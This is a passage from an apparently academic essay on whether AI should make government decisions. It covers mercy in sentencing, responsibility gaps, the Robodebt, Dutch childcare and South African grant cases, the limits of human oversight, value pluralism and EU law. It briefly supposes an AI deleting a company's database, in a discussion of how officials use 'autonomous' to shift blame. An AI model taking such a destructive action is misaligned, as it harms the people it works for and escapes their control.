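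This argument does not depend on religious belief, since an atheist can see why the right to grant amnesty belongs to the people who suffered. Catholic teaching adds that human dignity comes from God, who made people in his image, and that human mercy should imitate his. These premises are needed to show that no machine could ever have the dignity of a person or take part in forgiveness. Without them, the argument applies only to machines that have no share in a people's history and no standing among its members. That includes any AI likely to govern soon, but perhaps not every possible AI.

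Mercy towards an individual raises an old puzzle. If a woman stole food because her children were hungry, she deserves a lighter sentence, so giving her one is justice. If nothing in a thief's case calls for leniency, letting him off seems unfair to others who did the same and went to prison. Under the competence assumption, the AI would find every reason for leniency that a good judge would find, and probably more. A human could then add only leniency that nobody deserves. Huq takes this as a reason to reject mercy as the basis of a right, since nobody is entitled to undeserved leniency.

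People can have a right to be considered for something without having a right to get it, as job applicants do. In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), a case about a man on death row, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts might have to step in if an official decided pleas for clemency by flipping a coin. So a prisoner could claim that somebody with the power to spare him should at least think about it. But we would need a further argument to show that only a human being can give his plea proper consideration. The argument from South Africa might show this for pardons, if a pardon is the community's own decision to give up a punishment, but it would not rule out letting an AI pass the original sentence.

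### Who receives mercy

Mercy also tends to go to some people more than others. In 2011 the news organisation ProPublica found that white applicants for American presidential pardons had been nearly four times as likely to succeed as applicants from minorities. Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices therefore applies especially strongly to mercy. People who are refused mercy usually cannot appeal, as they could against an unfairly harsh sentence.

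Huq calls the effects of judges' discretion in ordinary sentencing "dismaying", and cites evidence from the American federal courts. Federal judges once had to follow guidelines that set a range for each sentence, based mainly on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made these guidelines advisory. Differences between judges then grew, roughly doubling by one estimate, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some studies also found a wider sentencing gap between Black and white defendants with similar cases.

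The same guidelines also show the danger of removing discretion. They reflected a 1986 law that treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people convicted of crack offences were Black. Judges who thought this unjust had to impose the long sentences anyway, until the Supreme Court let them depart from the ratio in 2007. The rule had harmed a minority for two decades even though it was applied consistently, and discretion helped to soften it. An AI required to follow the guidelines would have applied the ratio too. An AI with the authority to question the law might have identified the injustice sooner than the judges did, but it would then have as much discretion as they have.

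Susienka thinks that having to apply the law to particular people keeps judges asking whether the law is right. In 1993 two federal judges in New York, Jack Weinstein and Whitman Knapp, announced that they would take no more drug cases, partly because of the sentences they had to pass. Their refusal is a good example of what she means by bearing the moral weight, and it added to the pressure for reform. But this benefits society as a whole, and it would be little comfort to the people the judges had already sentenced.

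### People who would rather have the machine

Susienka accepts that someone from a group that courts have treated badly might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to prevent people from having one. This concession turns her objection into a claim that the person can give up, as defendants in many countries can give up their right to a jury. Such an argument supports giving people a choice of judge rather than banning AI judges.

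People would need a real choice between a human decision and an AI's. Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, often because defendants fear a much longer sentence if they insist on a trial. People could similarly give up a human decision to avoid a long wait. If a ruling on unemployment benefits took five minutes from an AI and eight months from a person, a claimant behind on her rent would choose the AI whatever she thought about dignity. A state that took the right to a human decision seriously would have to pay for enough officials to keep the wait short, and that money might otherwise have gone towards benefits.

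Other people may also have a stake in the choice. Susienka notes that judges owe respect to victims as well as to defendants. A man accused of rape might want an AI to try him because he expects it to be less emotional, while the woman who accused him wants to tell a human being what happened. If both have a claim to recognition, his preference cannot decide for her. A person could hear them both and then let an AI decide the case, but by Susienka's standard neither would have a judge who bore the weight of the decision.

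Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on citizens feeling an "effective responsibility" for their society and that people thrive partly by exercising it. A defendant could not give up that responsibility on everyone else's behalf. Like Mill's objection to the good despot, this argument mostly concerns what happens to people when they stop making serious decisions. It gives a society a reason to keep some human courts open even if every defendant would prefer the machine, but it doesn't give any particular defendant a complaint about the court that tried him.

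## Responsibility: who answers when a machine decides

Suppose an AI that runs a country's pensions wrongly stops a retired miner's payments, and he loses his home before anyone notices. The engineers had tested the system carefully, and the legislature had adopted it because it made far fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. The miner may get his money back, but he will probably also want to know who did this to him, and there may be no answer. On one view, this alone makes it wrong to give a machine such power, however few people it harms.

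### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. With most machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility is harder to assign when machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough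 control over a machine to be responsible for what it does.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. A human pilot would be tried for a war crime. But the programmers could not predict or control a system designed to choose for itself, and Sparrow thinks that eventually the officer who sends it into battle could not either. Blaming the machine would make sense only if we could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot control but who are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

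He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* do so, because he thinks we owe even our enemies someone who can be held responsible for killing them. Without that, he says, "we treat our enemy like vermin". A state presumably owes its own citizens at least as much, so the argument extends to government:

1. When a government seriously wrongs someone, somebody must be able to answer for it.
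2. When a machine decides by itself, often nobody can.
3. So governments should not let machines decide by themselves.

The competence assumption does not defeat this argument and may even strengthen it. If the pension system had been worse than the clerks, the miner could have blamed the legislature for adopting it. A better machine is more reasonable to adopt, which leaves him fewer people to blame.

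### What it means to answer for something

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it, are to blame for it, owe an explanation for it or owe compensation for it. These often go together, but not always. A storm causes damage without being to blame for it, and parents may pay for a window their child broke although they did nothing wrong.

The machine caused the miner's loss, so there is no gap about causation. Compensation does not have to depend on fault. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies spread the cost through taxes and insurance. New Zealand has paid for the treatment of accidental injuries this way since 1974, whoever caused them. A state could do the same for everyone its AI wrongly harmed.

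The miner could ask why the machine stopped his pension, and the machine might or might not be able to produce an accurate explanation. He could also ask why the state put a machine in charge of pensions and kept it there. Only people can answer that second question, and legislators can do so as long as there is a legislature.

The remaining issue is blame. The miner cannot sensibly resent a machine that is not a moral agent, and it would be unfair to resent people who took every reasonable care. So a machine ruler leaves a real gap in responsibility only when it comes to blame, and only when no human was careless or dishonest.

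The argument is much weaker than it first appears because "answer for" has two meanings. If it means explaining and compensating, the first premise is very plausible, but the second is mostly false. If it means deserving blame, the second premise is sometimes true, but the first then requires every serious wrong to have a culprit. An instrumentalist can reply that when a harm has no culprit, everybody behaved well, which is hardly a reason to go back to a system that harmed more people. Sparrow would answer that the miner lost his home because of a decision, and that leaving nobody responsible for such a decision is disrespectful. I think this objection has some merit, but it looks like a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and a fairly weak one once the state has apologised and paid.

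### Robodebt

When automated government has gone badly wrong, people have usually been to blame. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and calculated welfare debts from averaged income. Officials had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, people had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with years-old payslips.

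According to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate report, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging while the Robodebt scheme was running. An appeal would have tested the method in public, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method against other people. It stopped only after a Federal Court case in late 2019.

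In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. A Royal Commission then heard from 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its final report, in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for prosecution.

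The machine did not create a responsibility gap here. Any clerk could have averaged the incomes, and any competent lawyer could have seen the problem. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw. In his view, people chose Robodebt, but automated data-matching made it possible. It let the government send hundreds of thousands of demands without an official having to review each person's circumstances and decide that she owed the money.

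It took eight years and a Royal Commission to establish who had done what, and the commission relied on officials who were willing to talk, which can be risky. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that an employee of the welfare agency says she was mistreated for taking part.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused at least 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a family that failed to pay a small part of its own childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes.

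From 2013 the authority used a program that learned from past cases to pick out risky applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program worked. One factor in the risk score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why the scores were high. So the official could not have told a mother why the authority had singled her out.

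This case is closer to Matthias's gap than Robodebt was, because the program had learned some of its own rules and its choices could not be fully explained. But a great many people were still to blame. People decided to let the program use nationality, and people applied the all-or-nothing rule, which caused most of the harm and would have ruined families just as thoroughly if they had been chosen by lottery. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019.

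In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee reported that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". Few of them faced personal consequences. The government resigned the following month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gave the tax authority immunity as part of the state.

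### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with no income during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, less than half of what the government estimates a person needs for food alone. New rules in April 2022 required online applications, lowered the income limit and made an automated check of applicants' bank accounts decisive. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The lower income limit must explain part of that fall. The government later raised the limit to R624 a month.

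Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. The bank check counted any money that arrived in an account as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives a temporary loan and money received for somebody else as examples. A second check used government databases that both sides agreed were unreliable, so people could lose the grant because an old record showed them as employed or studying. People who appealed could not submit new evidence.

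Twala (2025) found these rules unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge noted that the government estimated that over 18.3 million people had insufficient means but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. He concluded that it was using the automated checks to keep people off the grant and save money. He also called it "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own databases.

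The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The challengers' lawyer said the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants, and that 99 per cent of about a million appeals a month failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The department's lawyer replied that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

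It was clear whom to sue, and two ministers and the social security agency were in court defending rules they had made or administered. But when a woman was refused the grant because her brother had paid his rent through her account, she could not get anyone to listen to that explanation. The Global Center on AI Governance, which advised the court as an outside party, argued that decisions about survival require individual reasons people can understand, and that such a decision does not escape the law "because a machine produced it".

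### Hiding behind the machine

In all three countries, then, officials mostly used machines to avoid blame they still deserved. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think the word "autonomous" encourages this. If an AI deletes a company's database, saying it acted autonomously sounds like a full explanation and draws attention away from the people who trained the system, gave it permission to delete things and put it to work.

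Their point is a good one about the AI systems that governments have used so far, but it applies less well to rule by AI, in which a machine would also make the policies. The Royal Commission could trace Robodebt to particular memos and meetings. If an AI had itself invented an unlawful method of calculating debts, the only human decision to investigate might be the one to put it in power. Forty years later, most of the legislators who made that decision would be dead. The miner's grandson could still hold somebody responsible if the law made each new legislature decide whether to keep the machine, because the current members would then have to defend their own choice.

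### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in war, but argue that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does.

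Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for something he could not control. That is less unfair if the officer volunteered, knew the risks and could have refused. The arrangement would also give him a strong reason to test the weapon before he signed.

It is less clear what it would do for the victims. Agreeing to be guilty of a wrong does not make someone guilty, but people can take responsibility without being guilty. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned, although an official inquiry later attached no blame to the government for the invasion. By resigning, he acknowledged that something had gone badly wrong while he was in charge, and he gave up an office he valued. If a minister had staked her job on the pension system and resigned because of what happened to the miner, the miner would have much of what he could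 reasonably want from blame.

A minister cannot resign over every mistake an automated system makes, because even an accurate system can make many when it decides millions of cases. A pension system with ten million members that made one serious mistake in every hundred thousand cases would still make a hundred. Resignation might suit a disaster such as Robodebt, but compensating people for individual mistakes would need a law that made the state pay without anyone having to prove fault. Governments have not been eager to pass such laws. Medsker and Virmani point out that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

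### Gaps among human rulers

Human governments also commit wrongs for which nobody answers. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl was told she was having her appendix out. When she discovered the truth and sued, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the judge was immune. She had someone to blame but could not get compensation from him. I doubt that many people would prefer her position to that of the miner, who could get compensation but might have nobody to blame.

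Harm can also result from the actions of many people who are each only slightly to blame, as in the Dutch scandal. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, recommends treating decisions by AI similarly, by dividing responsibility among designers, the organisations that use a system, its users and regulators, according to how far each could have foreseen the harm and intervened. She recognises that responsibility spread so widely may lose its moral weight. Many people did something wrong in the Dutch scandal, but if everyone who worked on the pension system acted well, there is no blame to divide.

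So the comparison with human governments suggests that we tolerate gaps in responsibility when we have good enough reasons, though it does not prove that machines create no new gap. Judges have immunity because the fear of being sued might keep them from deciding honestly, and most legal systems consider that protection worth the harm to people like the girl in Indiana.

Danaher had warned that robots would leave people's desire for retribution unsatisfied, but he later suggested that some responsibility gaps might be welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. During a pandemic, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel guilty for years, and the other patient's family may never forgive her. If a machine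 chose, nobody would have to carry that burden. Danaher thinks delegating such choices is sometimes the best way to deal with them, but not always, since there is also value in people facing up to them.

This is persuasive for the doctor but less so for the government. Somebody still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and somebody decided how many ventilators to buy. A health minister who never had to meet a grieving family might find it easier not to buy more. The suggestion is also little help in the ordinary work of government. Stopping the miner's pension was a mistake, and paying him would not have been tragic.

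### The official who signs

The usual remedy is to have a person approve the machine's decisions, so that someone can always be held responsible. Matthias described a practical difficulty with this in 2004, using the example of a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places that had no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he pointed out, nobody would need the machine. The South African government's argument about scale is similar, though it is weaker for appeals than for applications. Spending ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month would take about a thousand full-time staff, while checking 15 million cases at the same rate would take more than fifteen thousand.

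A bigger problem is that people are not very good at overseeing algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. In experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people used an algorithm's predictions to assess defendants and loan applicants. The predictions helped, but people still did worse than the algorithm alone and could not reliably tell when it was wrong. Green also argued that oversight makes governments too comfortable adopting bad systems, since they can say that a person is in charge.

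Later studies had mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands advice that other evidence suggested was wrong, and found that they trusted it no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, however, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this among 1,345 civil servants, possibly because the benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination. In 2025, the European Commission's research centre reported an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, in which people overseeing an AI were as likely to follow its advice when it discriminated as when it was fair.

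Overseers sometimes catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computerised risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault once caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, experience of similar calls and the authority to disagree. The Dutch official who received a high score without any reasons had much less information with which to judge it.

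Under the competence assumption, though, even good overseers could do harm. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they were not. An overseer who nearly always defers to a better machine adds little beyond formal approval, and one who often overrules it will probably cause more mistakes than she prevents.

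Her signature may also get her into trouble. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. She had been looking at her phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but the company had given her the almost impossible task of staying alert for hours while the car drove itself, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking.

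If a benefits officer has five minutes to approve each of an AI's decisions, blaming her for a mistake is unfair in the way Sparrow feared. It also does little for the victim, who learns the name of someone who could not have known better. Green would put the responsibility higher up. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the job and that any human oversight it relies on works, and then submit its case for public approval. The miner could then blame the head of the agency if she had skipped the tests or hidden the results. If she had done everything properly, he would still have nobody to blame for the loss of his home, but he would know who had decided to trust the machine and on what evidence.

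## Ends, means and discretion: which decisions an exclusion would cover

Responsibility for a machine's decisions is easier to assign when people have told it what to achieve. A legislature that orders an AI to reduce deaths from heart disease has made the moral choice itself. The most common compromise about rule by AI is therefore that people should set society's goals and AI should find the means. This would bar machines from choosing the goal in any decision, rather than from particular ministries or courts.

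### Sætra's technocracy

Sætra gives a detailed version of the compromise. A parliament with a smaller remit than today's could choose the goals, or citizens could choose them more directly using online tools. A constitution would limit the AI's powers, and a council of people would instruct and supervise it, watching for bias and unintended side effects. Human backups would have to be ready to take over. Since few people can check what a complex algorithm does, Sætra also treats educating the population as a precondition of the scheme.

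His simplest example is traffic. If the aims of traffic lights and speed limits are to keep vehicles moving and minimise casualties, an AI could adjust the lights and limits continuously. Drivers could go faster where there was little danger and would not wait needlessly at red lights.

Sætra follows the philosopher Arne Næss, who urged people to see technical questions as political and to judge the answers by their ultimate values. He therefore calls the arrangement a technocracy of AI, even though people choose the goals. But if the technical questions left to the machine are political, it may make some of the choices that the compromise was supposed to reserve for people.

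### Ten seconds of green

Imagine a city council tells an AI to minimise delay at a junction. The AI can give ten more seconds of green to the main road, where thirty cars are waiting with one person in each, or to a side street, where two buses are waiting with forty passengers each. Counting vehicles favours the main road by thirty to two, while counting people favours the side street by eighty to thirty. Planners often convert travel time into money, and one way is to value it at what the travellers earn. If the drivers earn £30 an hour and the bus passengers £10, an hour of everyone's time is worth £900 on the main road and £800 on the side street, which favours the main road again.

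The AI could be perfect at minimising any of these. Choosing between them settles who gets to work on time, and it would look like a technical setting. (None of the three counts the woman who is waiting to cross on foot.)

Sætra can reply that the council should choose the measure as well as the goal. That would work for a single junction, but the same problem arises wherever an instruction leaves something open. The council would also have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one broken leg, and whether noise in a quiet street matters more than noise in a busy one. A hospital budget would involve thousands of such choices, and people often don't know which of them matter until they see the results.

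In 1990, Oregon had to decide which treatments its public insurance for people on low incomes would leave out so that it could cover more of them. A commission ranked more than 1,600 combinations of illness and treatment by how much benefit each would bring for its cost. The first draft put capping certain damaged teeth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman if untreated. The method was working roughly as intended, because one operation cost as much as about a hundred caps, and a hundred small benefits can add up to more than one large one. The commission withdrew the list. Its next one gave more priority to saving lives, and the commissioners moved some treatments up or down by hand.

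The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this problem in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that administrators have to choose values and policies at the same time, because they discover how much they value something by seeing what they would have to give up for it. If he was right, Sætra's council could not write its instructions and then leave the AI to work. It would have to keep looking at actual policies and changing its mind, which is a large part of what legislatures do now.

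A capable AI could have shown the Oregon commission the consequences of its formula within minutes, and it might have predicted that people would object to the tooth caps. But some surprising results are improvements that people ought to accept, and somebody has to judge which ones.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought it impossible in principle to write down everything people care about and exactly how much, which might otherwise prevent such surprises. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict with one another and that we cannot grade them all on a single scale, a view called value pluralism.

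A small example shows why pluralism is a problem for a machine that maximises a score. A town can keep an old cemetery or build forty flats on the site. Many residents think that neither option is better. Most of them would also say that adding a forty-first flat wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two options were exactly equal. So in their view the cemetery is neither better than the forty flats, nor worse, nor equal. Philosophers such as Raz call options like these incommensurable.

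No score can represent this judgment. The machine must score the cemetery higher than the forty flats, lower, or the same. The residents reject the first two. If the scores are the same, then forty-one flats, which score higher than forty, must also score higher than the cemetery, and the residents reject that too.

One objection is that the residents are just unsure which option is better. Another is that the town must choose, and any choice will trade graves for flats at some rate, just as governments put an implicit price on a life when they decide that a safer road would cost too much. This is true, but it does not show that the right rate existed beforehand for a machine to find. Another town might keep its cemetery without either having made a mistake.

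The council could also do without a score and tell a language model in plain words to strike a fair balance between housing and respect for the dead. But a goal that vague lets the model decide how much each value counts, which is the kind of choice people were meant to keep. A precise goal would avoid this but leave out some of what people value.

Pluralism also limits the case for handing over the decision. If neither the cemetery nor the flats would be the better choice, even a very competent machine cannot be better at choosing between them, and leaving the choice to the residents would not make the result worse. The machine could still improve the options. For example, it could rule out a design that fits thirty flats on the site and keeps none of the graves if another fits forty and keeps a third of them. The residents could then choose among the remaining designs. They would need to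 be able to ask for others, since whoever picks the three plans on the ballot has made much of the decision.

### Livermore and the value of friction

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, the legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that a government might become dangerous if every goal took effect at once, even if people could state their goals perfectly. He thinks better design could address many faults of government algorithms, such as bias, and that the remaining drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefits. He worries more that government could become too efficient to be liberal.

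Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet resistance, whereas theorists often treat officials as agents who ought to carry out the wishes of the legislature or president above them. Administrators demand reasons, judges block orders, and officials delay policies they think are wrong. This slows the government down, and he believes it protects people from hasty or tyrannical decisions. He uses "algocracy", more narrowly than Danaher does, for algorithms that support institutions in which people really argue, and "algoarchy" for the result when algorithms have replaced those institutions. Putting a person in the loop would not prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day have nobody to argue with.

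This is a serious objection to the compromise, which would replace officials who could refuse with a system that pursues whatever goals it receives. It resembles the point about Harald Jäger at the Berlin Wall, but Livermore is thinking of whole institutions rather than one man's conscience, and of ordinary cases as well as emergencies. Caseworkers can respond to what a disabled claimant tells them about her life, and officials who issue environmental permits can listen to neighbours who have no formal standing.

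However, friction can serve bad ends as well as good ones. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional, Southern officials objected and delayed, and ten years later barely one in a hundred Black children in the South went to school with white children. Livermore's caseworker may also listen more kindly to some claimants than to others. People can contest decisions without relying on an official's sympathy. Abiri, for example, recommends an impartial review with published time limits, which could correct the rule as well as the individual result. But a review usually comes after someone has complained, whereas an official who refuses an order can prevent the harm.

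Language models already refuse some requests, so Livermore's claim that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders" is no longer quite right. But whoever controls a model can retrain it, and the retrained model could replace its predecessor in every office in the country. A government would have to dismiss or frighten thousands of people to get the same obedience from its human staff.

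His argument supports a limit on how much of government machines run in total, rather than a ban on their making any particular decision. Automating permits would pose little danger, but a state could go on to automate its tax audits and its prisons, until nobody was left who could say no. If a society had to choose which offices people should still run, the strongest candidates would be those whose cooperation an abusive government needs most, such as the police, the courts and the officials who count votes.

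### What Albania's AI minister decides

Livermore thinks public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, is one area where relying more on algorithms may be defensible. His example is Albania, whose government announced that an AI would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth over a billion dollars a year. The country has a recognised problem with corruption, and matching bids to requirements seems mostly technical. But he adds that even procurement can be political, since local officials sometimes use contracts to bring new communities into public life or to build alliances against the governing coalition. An algorithm designed to stop favouritism might also prevent these uses.

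This is the weakest of his examples. A legislature that wants new communities to win contracts can say so in the published criteria, where other bidders can see it and object. If an official quietly favours those communities instead, it is hard to distinguish this from favouring a relative.

Albania's system, Diella, is also much less advanced than the announcement suggested. Fortune (2025) reports that the government created it with Microsoft as an assistant on the state's online services portal, where it had helped with about a million inquiries and documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The presidential decree appointing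 the cabinet did not list Diella, and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the launch, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role.

There was still little sign of one in late 2026. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a release from the government's Media and Information Agency. In a later speech, Rama said work on the new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. He wants Diella to assemble a file on each business from more than forty public registers, and to oversee the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids. But the agency's summary of his plan, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that decision-making "will remain human", which would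 make Diella an influential adviser if it holds.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, although Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. Nobody has been convicted. The case illustrates why taking discretion away from procurement officers would not be enough if dishonest people could still change the machine's criteria.

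### Where the law draws the line

The test in European Union law is mostly how a decision affects an individual. Article 22 of the data protection regulation, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, restricts fully automated decisions. Even when a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, she can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. A statute that allows such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

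The European Commission gave two moral reasons for the rule, neither of which depends on the computer being wrong. When it proposed an early version in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they could not do if institutions looked only at their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that officials might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility.

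The rule may soon change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that under a Commission proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their position on the wider package of amendments on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the EU's institutions will negotiate next, so the existing article still applies for now.

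Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their behaviour or character and the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. A city could not use such a score to refuse a child a nursery place because her father had often returned library books late. The Act's preamble gives dignity, equality and non-discrimination as the grounds. The ban would apply even if a human official used the score to make the final decision, so the objection is to treating people this way, whoever does it.

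The Act also requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. This is a weaker duty than the one DW describes, which is to have a human sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The competence assumption would remove much of that reason, especially if the overseers made more mistakes than the machine. The duty was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026).

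Some national laws reserve decisions for people. Italy's law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, allows courts to use AI but leaves every decision on the facts, the evidence and the meaning of the law to the judge. In public administration, it allows AI only to support the official, who remains solely responsible. A narrower French rule, dating from 1978, forbids courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality.

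Other laws exclude machines by accident. The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least twenty-five and to have been citizens for seven years, and no AI can meet those conditions. The framers were not thinking about machines, so the clause is hardly a moral judgment about them.

### Five decisions compared

The moral objections apply more strongly to some government decisions than to others. The table roughly rates how strongly each objection applies to five kinds of decision if a machine makes them alone. The ratings compare the decisions with one another and do not show whether an objection outweighs the benefits of a better decision.

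| Decision | Publicity | Self-government | Domination, if nobody can overrule the machine | Moral agency | Dignity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
| Procurement | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | None | Some |
| Benefits | Strong | Weak | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Sentencing | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
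| Legislation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some |

Hardly anyone is wronged when a machine turns a traffic light red. The objections apply to the choice of whether to count cars or passengers. The council could debate and vote on that choice once, then review it every few years.

In procurement, the bidders are mostly companies, so the claim to recognition by another human being barely applies. But the money is public, and a firm that loses a contract needs to know why to challenge the result. People should therefore choose and publish the criteria. A machine could then score the bids, and there is good reason to use one where officials take bribes.

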